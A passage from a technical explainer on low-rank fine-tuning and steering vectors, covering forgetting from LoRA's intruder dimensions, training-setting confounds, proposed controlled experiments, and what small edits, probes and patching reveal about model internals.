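Full fine-tuning almost never produced intruder dimensions among a matrix's ten strongest directions. In Llama-2-7B, LoRA produced them at ranks up to at least 256, but not at rank 2,048 when the model trained on mathematics. A calculation suggests why low rank might encourage them. Suppose a weight change has a squared length of 64. If it acts equally along 64 perpendicular directions, it has a strength of 1 in each. At rank 1, it has a strength of 8 in one direction. If the original matrix's strongest direction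 has a strength of 5, only the rank-1 change can become the new strongest direction.

To test whether intruders cause forgetting, the researchers changed only their strength after training. For the strongest intruder in each matrix, with output direction u, input direction v and strength σ, they used

W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ.

Setting λ to 1 leaves the edited matrix unchanged, and setting it to 0 removes the intruder. For a rank-256 edit that taught Llama-2-7B mathematics, setting λ to 0.3 removed a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. On one of the RoBERTa tasks, setting λ to 0.7 also removed a third of the forgetting, without changing accuracy.

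A control experiment weakened a direction of similar strength in the original model, which made forgetting worse. This shows that weakening a strong direction doesn't always help. It doesn't rule out that shrinking other parts of the edit would help just as much, because the control didn't shrink any part of the edit.

LoRA caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning when the learning rate was high. The scaling factor also mattered. In both studies, the weight change is (α/r)BA, where r is the rank and α is a number the engineer chooses. Setting α to 8 at every rank, instead of to twice the rank, produced more intruders and more forgetting, even though the two settings have the same number of trainable parameters at each rank. Accuracy on the new task was about the same.

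When the researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, performance on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning at every rank, and fastest at the lowest ranks. They merged each LoRA edit into the weights before training the next, so intruder dimensions from earlier tasks remained and new ones accumulated. Small edits can therefore cause more forgetting when used repeatedly, even if a single one causes less.

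Engineers can also reduce forgetting without making the edit smaller. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) uses a sample of other data to estimate which changes would harm existing abilities, then penalises those changes during training. This reduced forgetting of the old material by about 4 percentage points compared with ordinary LoRA.

### How training settings can look like effects of size

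The α/r factor also affects how fast edits of different ranks learn. A rank-r update is a sum of r rank-1 parts, b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ + …, and every part has the same expected change in the first training step. If α is fixed, dividing by r turns the sum into an average, so the expected change in that step is the same at every rank. Thinking Machines used α = 32 and found that learning curves for different ranks were almost identical early in training. The best learning rate varied by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512.

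If α is instead twice the rank, as in Biderman and colleagues' experiments, α/r is always 2. The update is then a sum rather than an average, so at the same learning rate the expected first change is 64 times as large at rank 64 as at rank 1. If an experiment compares these ranks at one learning rate, researchers could mistake the effect of larger steps for that of more parameters. Biderman and colleagues avoided much of this problem by searching for a good learning rate for each method.

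LoRA's product form also changes how the edit learns. Take a single weight w, and suppose the loss would fall fastest if w moved by g. Full fine-tuning with a learning rate of η changes w by ηg. If the edit is instead a product ba, gradient descent changes b by ηag and a by ηbg. Multiplying out the new values, and ignoring the term in η², shows that the product changes by

η(a² + b²)g.

LoRA starts with b = 0. If a starts at 1, the first change is ηg, as in full fine-tuning. If a starts at 0.1, it is only 0.01ηg. The edit has the same two numbers and can reach the same values in both cases, but it learns 100 times more slowly at first in the second. (Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales each step, so the difference would be smaller in practice.)

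This may be why large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, whatever LoRA's rank. In Thinking Machines' test on 10,000 reasoning examples, the gap in loss between the two methods was small and shrank over time with a batch size of 32, but persisted with larger batches. Someone who tested only large batches might wrongly conclude that LoRA had too few parameters, when adding more wouldn't help.

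### Choices that the parameter count leaves out

Researchers often choose an edit's layer, strength and token positions by testing which ones work. These choices can carry information about the data, but the count of trained parameters doesn't include them.

Suppose someone computes 32 candidate vectors for Llama-3.1-8B, tries each at 32 layers and 10 strengths, and keeps the best combination. There are 32 × 32 × 10 = 10,240 options, and specifying one takes log₂ 10,240 ≈ 13.3 bits. The table compares these 13.3 bits with the size of the edit when each number is stored in 16 bits.

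| Trained numbers in the edit | Bits in those numbers | Addition from 13.3 bits of choices |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 65,536 | 0.02% |
| 13 | 208 | 6% |
| 1 | 16 | 83% |

The choices made during the search add negligible information to a full steering vector, but for an edit with one trained number, they contain almost as much information as the number itself. These comparisons use the most information that the search can add. If the 32 candidates are all trained vectors of the same form, the 65,536 bits can already describe any of them, so only the choice of layer and strength is extra.

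The calculation is very different if nobody trains the vectors on the desired behaviour. Mack and Turner trained theirs only to cause large changes in activations, then picked the ones that did something interesting. Only this selection used information about the behaviour, however many numbers each vector contained.

Even a few bits of selection can inflate the best score if the test is small. If 32 vectors had no effect on a model that guesses the answers to 50 yes-or-no questions, each would score 50% on average, but the best would typically score about 65% by luck. With 10,240 options, the best score would usually be higher still, unless many of the options gave nearly the same answers. Choosing an option on one set of questions and reporting its score on another avoids this problem.

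Comparisons between methods have the same problem if one method gets a more thorough search of its settings. In Shenfeld and colleagues' language-model experiments, the search favoured SFT, which was tried with eight times as many combinations of settings and still caused more forgetting. Comparisons of steering methods often search over strengths for a vector but not for the larger edit.

### An experiment that would isolate size

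A clean test would vary only the number of trainable parameters. It could work as follows:

1. Choose a frozen model, a dataset that its pretraining couldn't have included, a training objective and a fixed set of layers.
2. Create edits of increasing size, for example from 10 numbers to 10 million, so that each larger edit can produce everything the smaller ones can. TinyLoRA's random matrices would make this possible, because each larger edit could keep the previous matrices and add new ones.
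3. Give every size the same number of attempts to find good training settings, and select them on separate data.
4. Save each model throughout training, and compare versions with the same training loss and the same KL divergence from the original. A penalty with an adjustable strength could help to match the divergence.
5. Test these versions on new problems of the same kind, problems of a different kind and unrelated skills, using several random seeds.

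The smallest edits may never reach a low training loss, so edits of different sizes have to be compared at a loss they can all reach. The edits must also have the same form, because a steering vector and a LoRA differ in what they can express as well as in size.

The researchers should also report the results without matching KL divergence. If a small edit protects old skills because it keeps the model close to the original, then matching the divergence removes the benefit they want to measure. The unmatched comparison measures the total effect of size, and the matched one measures any effect that doesn't come from distance to the original model. If the advantage of small edits disappeared only after matching, an engineer could get the same benefit from a larger edit with a KL penalty.

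The closest study so far is a small one, *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (June 2026). Rottman, Tonin and colleagues trained LoRA edits at six ranks from 4 to 128 on three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, using GRPO on GSM8K for 300 steps and keeping the data, layers and learning rate the same. KL divergence from the original model rose with rank in all three models, and was about ten times as large at ranks 64 and above as at ranks 16 and below. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K after training without a KL penalty.

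| Model | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 76.0% | 77.5% | 77.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 68.2% | 68.2% | 68.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B-it | 48.2% | 49.1% | 52.3% |

On Qwen and Llama, the higher ranks changed the model more, for little or no gain. In a separate comparison on Gemma, full fine-tuning ended with a reward of zero without a KL penalty and 3 with one, while rank-16 LoRA ended just below 4 in both cases. This suggests that a low rank can partly substitute for a KL penalty.

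Rottman and colleagues also derive an upper limit on KL divergence that grows with rank, but only for a one-layer network. Their formula leaves out the α/r factor, and they don't report the value of α they used in the experiments. If α grew in proportion to the rank, larger steps could explain some of the rise in divergence. The shared learning rate may also have been too high for full fine-tuning, which usually needs a lower one than LoRA.

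The study ran each setting with only one random seed and didn't match the edits on training loss or KL divergence. It also didn't test a wide range of unrelated skills. The closest test was GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Without the penalty, all three models scored slightly lower at rank 128 than at rank 4, as we would expect if a larger divergence caused forgetting. But the percentages imply a test of 198 questions, so the differences are only one, four and five answers, and scores at the ranks in between varied by more than that.

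## What does a successful small edit show about how the model works?

A successful small edit is good evidence that the frozen model already contains most of what the new behaviour needs. It is weaker evidence that the model normally represents the behaviour along the edited direction, because an edit can work through a pathway the model doesn't ordinarily use. It also doesn't show that this direction is the only one that works, since several orthogonal vectors can have similar effects.

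Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside models, often use small edits to infer how a model represents something. For example, if adding one vector makes a model refuse requests, they argue that the vector is too small to contain instructions for writing a refusal, so the frozen model must supply them. They conclude that the model probably already represents refusal along the vector's direction. The evidence that the vector can't contain the instructions is much better than the evidence for this conclusion.

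### What a probe can learn by itself

The same problem arises with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property from a model's activations. If a probe can tell nouns from verbs, the model may represent grammar. But *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out that the probe could instead recognise the word "walk" and memorise that it is a verb.

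Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They give every word a random label and use that label wherever the word appears, so "walk" might always count as an adverb. The model had no reason to learn these labels, so the probe must learn them itself. The probe's selectivity is

accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

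Suppose a large probe scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control, while a linear probe scores 96% and 71%. Selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is 5 points for the large probe and 25 for the linear one. The linear probe therefore gives better evidence about the model, although it is slightly less accurate on the real task. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy at labelling parts of speech.

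Selectivity, the gap between a probe's scores on a real task and a control task, is an imperfect measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks reward pure memorisation because they give each word only one label, whereas a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that a model's activations can't help a probe predict random labels.

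A control also has to be able to use the same shortcuts as the probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would work when copied into another run. Activations from earlier in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position, which left that shortcut available. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

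### Control tasks for edits

An engineer can apply the same test to an edit by training it on the real task, then training a second edit of the same form to give random answers to the same questions. If the second edit can learn the random answers, the first edit's success on the real training questions is only weak evidence about the frozen model.

For the smallest edits, we can calculate part of the control's result without running it. Suppose the control has 7,500 yes-or-no questions whose answers are chosen by coin toss. The finite-class bound gives at least a 95% chance that no setting of a 13-number, 208-bit edit gets more than about 60% of them right. If such an edit gets 90% of the real answers right, most of that accuracy must come from the frozen model or from regularities in the questions.

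A steering vector for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B can hold far more than 7,500 bits, so counting bits can't rule out that it memorises all the answers. Finding out would require training the control edit. Li and colleagues ran a similar test on their digit classifier, which needed far more trained parameters to fit random labels than to fit real ones.

A frozen model can also help an edit to memorise. Tan and colleagues found that the same LoRA stored different amounts of information on different frozen models, so a control score depends on both the edit and the model. As with probes, a high control score makes the evidence inconclusive but doesn't show that the model lacks the behaviour.

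### When the map does the work

Researchers sometimes look for representations more complicated than a single direction. They propose an algorithm that the model might use, then look for a map between the algorithm's variables and the model's activations. To test the map, they change a variable, convert the change back into activations and check whether the model's output changes in the same way as the algorithm's.

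This test is too easy to pass if there is no limit on the map. For a finite set of questions that each produce different activations, the map can be a lookup table that assigns any value we like to each set of activations. When we change a variable, the table can return the activations from another question where the model already gives the predicted answer. The model then seems to follow the algorithm, but only because of how we filled in the table. We could match the same model to many different algorithms in this way.

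Allowing only linear maps prevents this, but they may miss what the model really does. Suppose a concept is present when two numbers in the activation are (1, 0) or (0, 1), and absent when they are (0, 0) or (1, 1). No single direction separates the two groups, although a small nonlinear network could. The non-linear representation dilemma is that a linear map may miss a real representation, while a more flexible map can find one that isn't there. For the same reason, a steering vector's failure doesn't show that the model lacks the concept.

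### A vector for mathematics that promotes one word

Even when the frozen model accounts for most of an edit's success, it may contribute something unexpected. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train a vector at a single layer. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer produced about half the gain from full fine-tuning.

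No later layer processes this vector, so its effect is easy to calculate. The model scores each token t by multiplying the final activation h by a vector uₜ for that token. If we ignore the rescaling step before this, adding s changes the score to

uₜ·(h + s) = uₜ·h + uₜ·s.

The term uₜ·s is the same for every input. It was large for the token "To", whose vector had a cosine similarity of 0.37 with s. On 1,000 prompts, s raised the probability of "To" more than that of any other token, mainly at the start of the answer.

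To check this explanation, the researchers added the word "To" to the end of each prompt and ran the unedited model. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the gain from the vector. The vector therefore seems to represent a way of starting an answer, not mathematical reasoning. The unedited model can already do the reasoning, but starting with "To" makes it more likely to.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the last-layer vector had a smaller effect and mainly promoted "Step". Adding this word to the prompt also helped. When the model always chose its most probable token, adding the word helped more than the vector did, perhaps because the vector keeps acting after the first token.

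A vector added one layer earlier was harder to interpret because it still passes through the last layer's attention and MLP. To find out which parts mattered, the researchers added it at different points in the last layer. In Qwen, adding it after attention kept over half of its gain, and adding it to the values of one attention head recovered the rest. Attention weights add up to 1, so adding a constant to every value shifts the head's output by the same amount, whichever tokens the head attends to. The vector therefore acted mostly through the MLP and the final token scores, not by redirecting attention. It promoted "To" as well, along with words such as "calculations" and symbols that begin Python comments. In Llama, no single head accounted for the rest of the gain.

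In their earlier paper, Sinii and colleagues compared vectors from several layers of Llama with the token vectors. The closest tokens were programming terms and people's names at layer 2, and included "correctness" and "precision" at layer 17 and "because" and "therefore" at layer 30. These themes are suggestive, but another language model sorted the tokens into them, and the researchers warn that the comparison leaves out everything later layers do to the vector. Sorting the tokens closest to random vectors in the same way would show how easily such themes appear by chance.

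*Small Vectors, Big Effects* also tested whether vectors trained in one model work in related models. Vectors trained in every layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave its Instruct version 94% of the gain it got from its own vectors. This suggests that the useful directions existed before instruction training and survived it. But vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct slightly worse. Vectors from plain Llama-3.1-8B raised its Instruct version's score from 3.3% to 17.0% with one prompt layout, but with another the score barely changed, going from 11.8% to 11.7%. So some of the transferred effect may be specific to the prompt layout.

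### Reading a rank-1 LoRA

A rank-1 LoRA is larger than a vector, but still fairly easy to inspect, because a single number, Ax, sets how much of B it adds at each matrix. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) applied one to all seven types of matrix in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and trained it on 1,000 pieces of reasoning written by DeepSeek R1. It produced 73% to 90% of the gain from full fine-tuning on three tests. The model has 64 layers, so the whole edit gives 7 × 64 = 448 numbers to inspect for each token.

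For each of these 448 numbers, Ward and colleagues collected the 64 passages where it was highest and asked a language model to describe what they had in common. One number was consistently high at the word "Wait", and another at numerals that mark positions in the names of molecules. But only 22% had one clear meaning, roughly the same share as for ordinary MLP neurons. A sparse autoencoder split the 448 numbers into about 2,000 features, of which 62% had a clear meaning. A low-rank edit can therefore still mix many patterns.

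The researchers also switched off parts of the edit. Removing all its attention parts lowered performance but left the model better than before training. Removing all its MLP parts lowered performance much more and put the model below its original score on one of the three tests. This shows that the MLP parts matter, but doesn't test whether the descriptions of individual directions are accurate.

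Their test of those descriptions was inconclusive. When they used the directions as steering vectors, they often saw no effect until the strength was more than 50 times normal, at which point the model tended to write "Wait" and backtrack. Descriptions based on Ax cover when part of an edit is active, but not what adding B then does to the model.

### Does the unedited model use the direction?

An edit may produce the intended behaviour through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied activation patching, which copies part of an activation from one run of a model into another. They showed that patching along a direction can make the model behave as if a feature had changed, when the patch has actually activated a normally dormant pathway.

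As a toy example, suppose an activation contains two numbers, c and d. The first is 1 if the prompt mentions Paris and 0 if it mentions Rome, but no later layer uses it. The second can make the model answer "France", but it is 0 for every ordinary prompt. The model uses other numbers to tell the cities apart.

| Patch from the Paris prompt (1, 0) into the Rome prompt (0, 0) | Result | Does d change? |
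|---|---|---|
| c only | (1, 0) | No |
| d only | (0, 0) | No |
| Along the diagonal direction (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | Yes |

The diagonal direction combines c, which carries information about the city, with d, which affects the answer. Patching along this direction can make the model answer "France", so the direction can seem to represent Paris. Testing c and d separately shows that this interpretation is mistaken. Makelov and colleagues explore what further evidence patching needs, and they don't conclude that it is useless for interpretability.

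Training a vector makes this problem more likely, because gradient descent can change d directly and nothing makes it favour directions that the model normally uses. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, found a possible sign of this. Vectors trained to reproduce the effects of reinforcement learning had only 1% to 2% of their squared length in the tenth of directions along which the frozen model's activations vary most, compared with about 10% for a random vector.

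The vectors therefore act mostly along directions where ordinary activations vary little. This doesn't prove those directions are dormant, because a feature that appears only in rare passages also adds little to average variation but can still matter when it appears.

### Several directions for one behaviour

Cai and colleagues also tested whether an effective direction is unique. They first trained a model by reinforcement learning, then trained one vector per selected layer of the frozen original to imitate it. After that, they trained a second set of vectors, with each one at right angles to the first vector in its layer. They did this by removing any overlap after every training step:

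v ← v − Σ [(v·vⱼ)/‖vⱼ‖²] vⱼ,

where the vⱼ are the earlier vectors at that layer. They repeated this for further sets and tested each set alone.

On science questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 67.5% with the first set and 62.0% with the eighth. Later sets generally did worse, but the decline was smaller in larger models. An interpretability researcher who had found only the first set might have called its direction at each layer "the" direction for the skill, but the eighth set would have supported the same claim about completely different directions.

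Eight perpendicular vectors could all act through the same mechanism, though. Suppose later layers respond only to the first number in a two-number activation. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but both raise that number by 1. Similarly, eight perpendicular vectors could each have a cosine of 1/√8, or about 0.35, with one shared direction. Each would then need to be about 2.8 times as long as a vector pointing along that direction to have the same effect.

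*Small Vectors, Big Effects* found fewer good alternatives. At two middle layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, each new perpendicular vector did worse than the previous one. The paper contrasts this with Jacob and Turner's 2024 report of more than 800 perpendicular vectors that make a model write code. The disagreement could arise because Cai and colleagues edited several layers at once and trained the vectors to copy another model, whereas Sinii and colleagues edited one layer and used only rewards.

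Training also seems more likely to reach some solutions than others. When Cai and colleagues used vectors to copy models trained by full fine-tuning and by LoRA, each vector for one model resembled the vector at the same position for the other more than it resembled later ones. Across six pairs of science topics, skills also transferred better when the vectors were more alike. But Wang and colleagues, in their study of out-of-context reasoning, got quite different directions from different random seeds, so this tendency isn't always strong.

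### Where an edit works

Sinii and colleagues trained single-layer vectors for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Their results suggest that the layer where a vector works best is not necessarily where the model keeps the relevant skill. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests, with layers numbered from 0 to 27.

| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 14.3% |
| Vector at layer 0 | 35.1% |
| Vector at layer 16 | 40.1% |
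| Vector at layer 22 | 35.5% |
| Vector at layer 23 | 20.9% |
| Vector at layer 24 | 21.1% |
| Vector at layer 25 | 38.2% |
| Vector at layer 27 | 29.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8% |

Vectors worked at almost every layer, so these results don't identify a single location. Vectors at layers 23 and 24 scored poorly, and the researchers traced the problem to a step at the start of layer 25 that rescales the activations. A vector added just after this step worked well again, so the earlier ones probably failed because their effect didn't get through it. The poor scores therefore don't show that layers 23 and 24 have nothing to do with mathematics.

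The best location also depends on the form of the edit. Cai and colleagues found that constant vectors worked well in early and middle layers but poorly near the output, while LoRA and full training of a single layer worked at every depth they tested. Letting the vector's strength depend on the token's activation improved the results at all four late layers they tried. An edit with the same number of parameters but a constant strength didn't bring the same improvement. This suggests that the late layers could support the behaviour if the edit took a suitable form.

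### From a vector to named components

Another approach is to use a steering vector to find which parts of the model already contribute to a behaviour. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, turn the vector into small weight edits to individual attention heads and MLP neurons. For a component with weights W, they calculate

g = cos(v, Wμ),

where v is the steering vector and μ is the component's average input. If g is positive, the component usually pushes the model towards the behaviour, and if it is negative, it pushes the other way. The edit is

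ΔW = λv̂k̂ᵀ,

where v̂ is v scaled to length 1 and k̂ is Wᵀv̂ scaled to length 1. The strength λ has the same sign as g, and is zero if g is too close to zero. With a cut-off of 0.1 and a scale of 0.5, for example, a component with g = 0.3 gets a strength of (0.3 − 0.1)/0.5 = 0.4, and one with g = 0.05 gets no edit.

Multiplying this out shows what the edit can do. For an input h, the component's output along v̂ changes from v̂ᵀWh to

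(1 + λ/‖Wᵀv̂‖) · v̂ᵀWh.

The edit only multiplies what the component already writes along that direction, so it has no effect when the component writes nothing there. This makes it harder for the edit to activate a dormant pathway in the component, although later layers could still respond unusually.

Sun and colleagues found that editing a few attention heads was enough to make a model refuse harmful requests more often and favour true answers more. To shorten a model's reasoning, they had to edit MLP neurons across many layers. At the same performance on other tasks, their method beat the strongest steering baseline by 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening reasoning.

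This is more specific evidence about the model than a single added vector can give, but it still depends on that vector. Another vector with the same effect could give different values of g and so pick out different components. The number of edited components also depends on the cut-off, which the researchers chose by testing which settings best produced the behaviour. A stronger test would start from several perpendicular vectors for the same behaviour and check whether they pick out the same heads and neurons.
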